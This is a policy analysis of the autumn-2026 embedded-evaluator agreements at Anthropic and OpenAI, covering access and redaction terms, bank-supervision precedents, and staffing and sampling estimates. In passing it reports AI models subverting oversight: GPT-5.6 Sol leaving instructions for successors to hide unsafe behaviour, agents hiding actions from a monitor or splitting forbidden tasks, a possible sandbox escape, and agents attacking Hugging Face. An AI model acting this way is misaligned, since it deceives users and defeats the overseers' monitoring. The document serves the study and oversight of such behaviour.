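The agreements of autumn 2026 determine what evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish, so how much the next reviews can achieve depends on them. Anthropic's terms are considerably more generous than OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's pledge and what followed

In September Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards slower AI development. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. Evaluators came first because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to make those competitors do the same.

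Settling the details took another month. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced METR's terms the next day.

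The six METR employees have office space, company hardware, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their basic technical design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

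Binding agreements also separate the team from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team finds. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR staff at OpenAI probably cannot learn from a weakness their colleagues discovered at Anthropic until the team publishes it.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR disputes a redaction in public, it is not allowed to reveal what Anthropic removed.

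Accenture's terms are less clear. In September Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but a month later only METR had it. Anthropic then described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is not exclusive, and it will also work with other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

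| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Tests of models and safeguards, alignment assessments |
| Duration | No end date reported | No end date reported; investment planned over five years |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Employee-like access promised, more limited access in October |
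| Choice of staff | Not reported | Not reported |
| Contact with employees | Staff encouraged to share information | Direct contact promised, rules not reported |
| Payment | None from Anthropic | Paid by Anthropic |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Not reported |
| Disclosure of limits | May describe limits on its work and dispute redactions | Not reported |
| Escalation of disputes | Not reported | Not reported |

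Accenture also does a lot of other business with AI developers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture and Anthropic planned to train 30,000 people on Claude to help clients use it. In March Accenture announced a security product powered by Claude, and it expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in the coming year. An Accenture team that published a damaging report on Claude would therefore be criticising a product its colleagues sell.

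*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors, and a slower pace of development overall. Amodei described Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time.

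Amodei also argued that competition can spread good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman promised to match Amodei's evaluator pledge the same day Amodei made it, which fits this account. But a competitor can adopt a practice in name while offering much weaker terms, so the details of OpenAI's agreements matter.

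### OpenAI's four pilots

The largest team will come from Apollo Research, which plans to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning models' attempts to undermine the safeguards meant to control them or later versions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

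Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will get relevant code and training data, and it can query versions of a model saved at different points in training. It will also see reinforcement learning results, including the available reasoning and the rewards the model received. This should help Apollo find out when an unwanted behavior appeared and whether training rewarded it, which nobody could learn from the finished model alone. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

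Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to "a handful" of models for six weeks from early December. The end-of-year holidays fall in that period and may reduce their working time.

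METR's alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but within the agreed access METR can decide what to look for and revise its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a broader review of its monitoring, but the two organizations have not settled the review's scope.

Mother Jones called the details of Goodfire's work the vaguest of the four (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems and will use its tools to monitor training runs, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment.

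| | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models subvert safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Misbehaviour in one training run | Internal workings of models during training |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Relevant code, data, models and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access", not defined |
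| Choice of staff | Not reported | OpenAI must approve each person | Not reported | Not reported |
| Contact with employees | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | Approved researchers | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; rules not reported |
| Payment | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None | Not reported |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Not reported | Not reported |
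| Disclosure of limits | May explain redactions, refused attestations and unanswered questions | May report refused requests and their effect on its conclusions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Escalation of disputes | Not reported | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee | Not reported | Not reported |

METR accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

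Apollo and Transluce got better disclosure terms than METR and Redwood did, because they can tell readers whether a redaction weakened their conclusions. METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, but both expected later evaluations to be more transparent, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

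Transluce's terms still allow a report to mislead by being incomplete. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch deception reliably in the models it has released but miss it in a newer model that only its own staff use. Transluce could publish the reassuring result but not the alarming one. It could probably say that the restriction affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not see them.

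### When an employee tips off an Apollo evaluator

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator at lunch that OpenAI's monitoring software misses agents that split a forbidden task among themselves. He adds that his team switched the software off for a week in August because it was slowing down a training run. Both remarks are directly relevant to Apollo's fourth claim, that OpenAI could detect subversion.

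The engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved employees. According to Boise State Public Radio, Apollo must therefore involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with him. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list. But if the Apollo assessor asked to talk to him, OpenAI would learn that he had approached her. If he foresees this, he may decide not to approach her.

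If OpenAI approves the employee, he can tell the Apollo evaluator which run was affected and when. But under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If the August run is one of those Apollo may examine, the evaluator can check its records to see whether the monitor stopped producing alerts that week. If it is not, she has to ask for more access. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but an evaluator who cannot see the records will find it hard to tell whether a security objection is genuine.

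If she finds a week without alerts, she has established the shutdown independently and can report it. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, such as details that would help an attacker evade the monitor, but it is not allowed to remove the finding just because it is embarrassing. She can explain how the redactions affect her conclusion and how far readers can check it.

If she finds no records, she can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's story, and the company says it has a process for this. If OpenAI declines, she can say so and explain how the refusal limits her conclusions. She might write that OpenAI would not confirm information from an employee about its monitoring, and that Apollo therefore cannot tell whether the company would have detected subversion in August. Readers would learn that the monitor might have a problem, but perhaps not that OpenAI had switched it off.

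How worrying a refusal is depends on how often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless information. Suppose Apollo hears ten things informally, of which two are damaging. If OpenAI refuses to confirm those two and one of the eight harmless ones, two of its three refusals concern damaging information. If it refuses to confirm five of the harmless ones, only two of its seven refusals do. Refusing to confirm harmless information makes each refusal less alarming, so a company with something to hide has a reason to do it often. Apollo could reduce this problem by publishing how many attestations it asked for and how many it got. Transluce has said it will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved and declined.

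Some rule about attestation is reasonable, because the engineer might be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Without one, a false story could appear in a report that readers trust because outsiders wrote it. But Apollo could check his story without first telling his employer that he wants to talk. Anthropic encourages an engineer in his position to speak to METR as he would to a colleague.

### Why critics think the access is too narrow

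Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. She also objected that none of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other.

Evaluators who can see only agreed records would have to know what to ask for. If they could read ordinary staff messages, they might come across a warning like those that OpenAI failed to act on before the attack on Hugging Face.

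Mother Jones argued that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors examine and can set different terms for each of them. Splitting the work among four organisations can also leave gaps. If METR found a failure in its training run that should have shown up in OpenAI's tests, Transluce would be the natural group to investigate, but it could do so only if its agreement gave it the relevant tests.

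Thezvi raised a more basic objection, that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put this task first in his pledge. Apollo will see monitoring records and may notice if, for example, staff ignore OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but no assessor is assigned to check. The follow-up planned with Transluce for early 2027 would come closer to such a check, because it is meant to include information on how test results influence release decisions.

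The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers has added to the distrust. According to thezvi, all three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Thezvi does not say whether the dismissals were justified, which would depend on what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. But he warns that the dismissals may discourage others from talking to outsiders. If approved employees are afraid to speak, the rules on approved contacts will not help much.

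The three researchers see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they also know better than most outsiders what its employees can see. Transluce, which has no such dispute with the company, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

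In reply, Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen because they were the most important for checking particular safety claims. OpenAI says it developed the rules with input from the assessors to balance access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It also points out that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation.

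Companies have reason to worry about confidentiality, since an evaluator who has seen one company's training code could later work for a competitor, and METR is already inside two competing companies. But this concern explains limits on access to code and model designs better than limits on which employees evaluators may talk to, because an approved engineer may know as many secrets as an unapproved one. Anthropic also has valuable secrets, and it protected them by excluding categories of information rather than particular employees.

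The evaluators accepted the terms partly because outsiders are usually offered less. Transluce expects to see internal information that external evaluators have not generally had, and it regards the pilot as a first step towards a larger programme. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step. It considers it essential that OpenAI agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If the evaluators had refused, OpenAI might have had less demanding assessors, or none.

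Accepting these terms also carries a risk. There are no standards yet, and OpenAI says it wants to use the pilots to help establish best practice for the industry, so restrictions that evaluators accept as temporary could become normal. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, criticises the narrow scope but considers the collaborations reasonable if they lead to better ones. Transluce's second assessment will be an early test of whether they do, because OpenAI says it intends to give broader access but has not finalised the details.

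### How the terms compare with proposed standards

The researchers who signed the September letter on independence set minimum conditions on evaluators' ownership, their other business with developers, and how they are paid. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because of its commercial work with Anthropic. It could still meet the condition on payment, since the letter rules out payment from a developer only if it depends on the evaluator's findings.

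Transluce and METR do better on payment because neither accepts any from OpenAI for this work. Goodfire is harder to judge. Thezvi wrote that its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. If it had agreed to a sale, it would clearly have failed the letter's condition on ownership.

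An evaluator can meet all three of the letter's conditions and still be unable to see or publish anything important. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, which should help readers compare the pilot with other assessments. But an evaluator can use a standard to describe working conditions that don't meet it.

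METR asked for much more in October than it got from OpenAI in November. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators doing independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", which would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR had also proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal. METR may still learn a lot about the one training run, but it cannot say whether that run is typical.

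Apollo's own standard is stricter. It believes a truly independent evaluator needs the same access as an employee, including all the relevant data and records, even if the developer is trying to hide something unfavourable. John Steidley of Palisade Research gave the example of a model that may do well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, when only the training data can reveal whether the developer trained it to pass. OpenAI will show Apollo the training data that OpenAI considers relevant, which may not help if the company is dishonest.

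*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction, proposing four levels of assurance that range from time-limited audits to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots are much closer to the lower end, since they last weeks or months and OpenAI controls most of what the assessors see. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is more open, but it also requires some trust because it has three exclusions and relies on the company's own systems.

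### Who could act on a finding

If an evaluator finds a serious danger and the developer does nothing, someone else would have to force a change. The nearest candidate is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee will get Transluce's unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to it. The published terms give evaluators no other route to people who can stop a model's release, though the committee's members also oversee the company that wants to sell the model.

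The White House accord gives nobody a comparable power. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the pilots support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its evaluators or sent them away would face no legal penalty, though it would risk criticism and perhaps the president's displeasure.

The law Amodei proposed would go further by providing for embedded evaluators. A duty to admit evaluators would stop a company from removing them after a critical report, but would not by itself oblige the company to follow their advice. The proposed speed limits would restrict development directly, and evaluators inside the companies would be well placed to check compliance.

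The European Commission already has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it with the help of independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator's published finding could give the Commission a reason to use these powers. It is less certain how far they extend to models that a company uses only internally, and several of the pilots concentrate on training and internal use.

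Even a small chance of such a fine could change a company's decision. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The company in the earlier example left its monitor unrepaired because the repair cost $10 million and was worth only $8 million. A one-in-a-hundred chance of the maximum fine would add $12 million to that value, so the company would make the repair. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but the same chance of a fine one-fifth that size would still be enough.

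California can also penalise developers, though on a much smaller scale. SB 53, a state law passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Even if the company were certain to pay a single $1 million penalty, the repair would be worth only $9 million and the company would still not make it. Several violations, or the publicity of a court case, could change that decision.

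An evaluator who found that a developer had broken its own framework would give the attorney general a much stronger case than an outside critic could. METR may be able to do this at Anthropic, because it can publish assessments of the company's practices. OpenAI has not asked any of its four assessors to check whether it keeps its commitments, so they would probably find a violation only by accident.

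## How many advisers are needed, with which skills and for how long

METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo plans to place six inside OpenAI. These arrangements are too new to show whether six is enough. Bank supervision, which Amodei cited as a precedent, provides better evidence because economists have measured what happens when supervisors spend more or less time on a bank.

### A region that lost its supervisors

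In September 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. These associations took deposits and mainly made home loans. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Nearly all of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. The two remaining field supervisors split almost 500 associations between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

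In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) used the move as a natural experiment, since it had nothing to do with how the region's associations were performing and left their rules unchanged. Compared with associations elsewhere, those in the region raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points, and the gap was over 7 points by the end of 1985. The typical association's net worth was only about 3.5% of its assets, so even modest losses on the extra investments could have ruined many associations.

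Falling oil prices might also have pushed lenders in Texas and Louisiana towards other risks. But the result held when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states where oil mattered little. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar pattern. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), adds that failures cost more, partly because insolvent associations stayed open longer.

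At the beginning of 1986 the other regions promised 250 staff for six weeks of examinations, or 1,500 person-weeks, which is about three for each association. The region's associations stopped taking on extra risk once the visiting staff arrived, even though the visitors knew only what was in the files about them.

This is strong evidence that removing nearly all supervision does harm, but it is little evidence of whether a team of 50 does better than a team of 40. Examiners also became less experienced as their numbers fell. Kandrac and Schlusche report that 43% of examiners in the region were trainees in 1984, compared with 22% nationally. The staff who visited in 1986 also did more than inspect and advise. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. An association may have stopped taking risks because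 it expected someone to close it.

### Banks that get more attention than their peers

Smaller differences in supervision also seem to matter. The US Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors in each one concentrate on its largest banks. A bank can therefore get extra attention because the other banks in its district are small. The five largest banks in a district receive 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size that rank lower in their own districts, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog.

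Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched these banks with similar ones in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans, without lower growth or profits. In a 2019 version, the researchers estimated that these banks' share of non-performing loans (loans in or near default) was about 15 to 25% lower than their peers'. They also associated 20% more supervisory hours with 9 to 10% less volatile earnings. They could not observe how good the supervisors were, and the largest bank in a district may differ from its match in ways the data do not capture.

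It is unclear how the extra hours helped. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may give a bank's own risk managers more influence over its business managers, which would be another case of strengthening insiders who already want a change. But they acknowledge that a bank may also influence its supervisors and get more lenient treatment. A bigger team may be just as likely to defer to its host, since Kandrac and Schlusche cite a study by Agarwal and others that found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were.

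Amodei's comparison with banks therefore best supports having advisers on site. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of recent research on bank supervision, reports that examiners add information the public data lack, and that their information is more valuable when they work on site or nearby. In the 1990s, bank supervisors also began to rely less on yearly examinations, and to look more at how banks managed risk and less at the loans they held on a given day. Embedded evaluation is a similar move away from testing models just before release.

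The comparison with bank supervision is a much weaker guide to results, because a bank that does too little about a supervisor's confidential demand can face publicity, limits on its growth or a fine. An extra hour of an embedded evaluator's work will therefore probably change less than an extra hour of a bank supervisor's, even if both find the same number of problems. There are also far fewer evaluators than bank supervisors. By one 2024 estimate, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency alone employs over 3,000 full-time examiners.

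### Effort so far at AI developers

The AI engagements whose size is public differ greatly in effort. The figures below assume 21 working days, or 4.35 weeks, in a month.

| Engagement | People and time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, time on site | Three people, six days | 0.9 |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | 1.4 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Six people, four months | 24 |
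| METR at Anthropic | Six people, if full-time for a year | 72 |

The first two rows show how much a small team can do with a narrow question. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the two people who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it, and a possible way for the company's coding agents to escape their security restrictions. The review took six person-weeks. But the number of flaws they found does not show how many they missed.

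CNBC (2026) reports that leading developers employ thousands of people. A company with 3,000 staff would have 500 times as many people as Apollo's six-person team for its four-month pilot. Most of those employees sell products, run offices or do other work that Apollo does not need to follow. But six people cannot keep up with everything that several hundred researchers change in a week, so they will depend on staff to tell them what is new.

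The evaluation organisations are small too. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and its team at Anthropic takes up about an eighth of them. Sending six people to each of the five AI developers that signed the White House accord (leaving out Nvidia, which mainly makes chips) would take 30 people, over 60% of METR's staff.

### Reading 70,000 messages

In the Hugging Face investigation, a small team had a large amount of material. OpenAI's agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, and three people spent six days on site, which is at most 18 person-days. To read everything in that time, each person would have had to read roughly 3,900 items a day, or one every seven seconds for eight hours, with no time left for interviews. At a more reasonable minute per item, the reading alone would have taken more than seven person-months.

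The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are doing and why.

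Checking the agents' work also takes time. Checking their reading of just one item in 20, at five minutes each, would have taken the investigators about 290 hours, and they had only 144 hours on site. AI agents can reduce the number of people an investigation needs, but the work left for people grows with the amount of material and with how often the agents are wrong.

### How many records to sample

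When nobody can read everything, an evaluator can read a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of an AI developer's records contain some kind of misbehaviour, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring. The chance that one randomly chosen record shows nothing is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them all show nothing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the evaluator accepts a probability *b* of missing the behaviour entirely, she needs

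*n = ln(b) / ln(1 − f)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For behaviour in one record in 1,000 and a 5% chance of missing it, *n* is about 2,995. At five minutes a record she would need about 250 hours, or a month and a half of full-time reading.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Records to read | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 |

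If the behaviour is ten times rarer, the work takes ten times as long. Cutting the chance of missing the behaviour from 5% to 1% adds much less work, raising the middle figure to 4,603 records.

The formula assumes the evaluator recognises misbehaviour whenever she sees it. If she spots it only half the time, she has to read about twice as many records. It also assumes she samples from all the records. A sample from the runs a company has agreed to show her can't reveal anything about the others, however large the sample is.

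Reading records at random is impractical for finding the very rare events that may matter most. At this rate, one person would take about 130 years to find behaviour that occurs once in a million records. An evaluator has to look where she has reason to suspect such behaviour, or have software search for it. If she uses software, she also needs to know how often it misses the behaviour.

She can hide known examples of misbehaviour among ordinary records and see whether the software flags them. By the same formula, if it catches all of 59 hidden examples, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 cases of that type. This test works like the unannounced back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but takes days instead of years. It doesn't show how the software would handle a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to include.

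### An estimate for one developer

This section estimates how many people a developer would need to host if its evaluators did everything in Amodei's pledge and in OpenAI's four agreements. The estimate is based on the effort in existing engagements where that is public, and on guesses elsewhere.

| Task | Main skills | Assumed effort | Person-months a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess alignment and training | Machine-learning research | Two reviews the size of Apollo's pilot | 48 |
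| Test monitoring and safeguards | Security engineering | Six person-weeks each quarter, and as much again to check repairs | 11 |
| Read random samples of agents' records | Recognising misbehaviour in transcripts | 2,995 records a month | 19 |
| Check commitments and investigate incidents | Auditing, interviewing, knowledge of how companies make decisions | Two people, so that one is nearly always there | 20 |
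| Follow up advice and agree the text of reports | Clear writing, some law | One person | 10 |
| Total | | | 108 |

Someone who takes holidays, falls ill and attends training might supply ten working months a year, so the total comes to about 11 people. The answer depends heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others:

| Change to one assumption | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
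| One alignment review a year instead of two | 8 |
| Three alignment reviews a year | 13 |
| Samples that can find behaviour in 1 record in 100 | 9 |
| Samples that can find behaviour in 1 record in 10,000 | 28 |
| Nobody checks repairs | 10 |
| Someone on duty for incidents day and night | 14 |
| Staff need three months to learn the systems and leave after a year | 15 |
| Staff need three months to learn the systems and leave after three years | 12 |

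Filling one seat around the clock takes five people, because a week has 168 hours and one person working 40 hours a week, ten months in 12, covers an average of only about 33 of them. An evaluator who cannot order an agent's work to stop has less reason to work at night than the company's own security staff do, so cover in working hours, with someone on call, is probably enough.

Checking fixes takes only one more person, and it is worth doing because AI developers have often announced fixes that no outsider verified.

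The largest number is also the least certain, because the size of Apollo's pilot may reflect what Apollo could spare or what OpenAI would accept. Nobody will know whether 24 person-months were enough until Apollo publishes its two reports. If a review took twice as much work, it would need about five more people.

Six people supply 60 person-months a year. That would cover one alignment review, the monitoring tests, and the work of the two people who check commitments and investigate incidents, but would leave almost nothing for follow-up or regular sampling. Six is therefore a reasonable number if the team chooses its questions carefully, but too few to vouch for a whole company.

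### Skills and duration

Few people have all the skills in the table. Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and that organisations lacking some of it should subcontract or form consortia. A consortium is easier to staff, but it works only if its members are allowed to share what they find. The separate agreements at OpenAI do not guarantee this.

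The kind of person matters as well as the subject they studied. The savings and loan associations were overseen by examiners and supervisors. Examiners checked the financial statements for technical breaches of the rules and could not question what an association's assets were worth. Supervisors could judge for themselves whether managers were competent and whether a practice was dangerous. The move to Dallas removed most of the supervisors at once, while the number of examiners fell less steeply. Risk still rose, which suggests that the loss of the supervisors' judgement was the cause, but examinations also fell by 28%, so the two effects are hard to separate.

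An AI company whose team only checks whether it meets its published commitments would be in a similar position to those associations. A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework while training a model in a way the framework's authors never considered. At least some of the team should be able to read training code and argue with the people who wrote it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as safety culture, with automated checks of what changes quickly and extra reviews after a major release or incident. This suggests a small permanent team, with others joining for a few months at a time. In an October post linked from *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research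 says that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify its four claims about subversion. Its own four-month pilot provides deep access in places, but not persistent access.

Responding to an incident takes people who are available at short notice. The 250 bank staff of 1986 came from 11 other regions, which had already trained them. AI evaluation has no such reserve, and an organisation that commits all its staff to long engagements will have nobody to send the next time a group of agents attacks somebody. Keeping two or three experienced people free would give it someone to send, though it would look wasteful in most months.

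### Access or people

In 2024, people in the field disagreed about what was limiting outside evaluation. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside body could carry out a strong audit at the time. METR accepted that it was somewhat short of capacity and could not promise all the leading developers a thorough evaluation at short notice. But it thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for work that needed few people, such as placing one METR employee inside a company to observe.

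Suppose an AI developer has one serious flaw, and each evaluator who can see the relevant records has a 20% chance of finding it, independently of the others. If the company opens only half its records, chosen without regard to the flaw, the team's chance of finding it is halved.

| Evaluators | Chance of finding the flaw with half the records | With all the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
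| 2 | 18% | 36% |
| 6 | 37% | 74% |
| 12 | 47% | 93% |

For a lone evaluator with half the records, adding a colleague raises the chance of success nearly as much as getting full access. For a team of six, full access helps far more than adding people, because it doubles the chance of success while doubling the team adds only 10 percentage points. Once a team has full access, it can improve its chance only by adding people.

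The model overstates the value of access in one respect, because six people given twice as many records may search each of them less thoroughly. This happened in the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI more than quadrupled the number of transcripts while the team stayed at three. The model also overstates the value of extra people, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things. But if a company withholds the records that would embarrass it, the flaw will be in the withheld half more often than chance would suggest, which makes access more valuable.

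METR's 2024 view still fits OpenAI, where METR may study a single training run and six more people would mostly study the same run in greater detail. It no longer fits Anthropic so well, because the METR team there can see roughly what the company's own risk teams see, which is more than six people can examine. Across the industry, the shortage of people will get worse as access improves. Placing 11 evaluators at each of five developers would take 55 people, more than METR's entire staff, and METR would still have other research to do.

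### Money and recruitment

METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. If each embedded evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, teams of 12 at five developers would cost $30 million a year, and METR's new money alone could pay for them for more than two years. If competition from AI developers pushed the cost to $1 million each, the money would last about 14 months. So money is probably not limiting the number of evaluators at METR this year.

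Other organisations have had less to spend. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) said its leaders spent much of their time raising funds and that it was still looking for philanthropists to commit millions of dollars over the long term. It had hired five full-time staff in six months, all of them its first choices. At that pace, filling 60 posts would take six years. Hiring can go faster when money is available. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. However, the skills it needs are probably more common than the ability to find misaligned reasoning in a training run.

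Who funds evaluators affects their independence as well as their number. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety. California's governor recently signed two bills along these lines, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other a public register of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for income could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation, to maintain quality as the field grows. Strict entry requirements would reduce the number of people available in the short run, so a licensing body would have to decide how many weak evaluators to accept to avoid having too few.

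Evaluation organisations compete for staff with the companies they evaluate, which have raised tens of billions of dollars. They cannot match every offer, but the move to Dallas shows the risk of offering too little. The head of that office had told his superiors before the move that supervision took unusual skills that no job market could readily supply. Relocation packages were still limited to save money, his staff left, and a government drive to cut jobs discouraged hiring replacements. The region went without normal supervision for about two years, which proved very expensive.

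### Leaving, and moving on

An adviser who hopes to work for an AI developer soon has a reason to be gentle with it, and one who has just left a developer may be either reluctant or eager to criticise former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These periods would also ease developers' fear that an evaluator will take their secrets to a rival.

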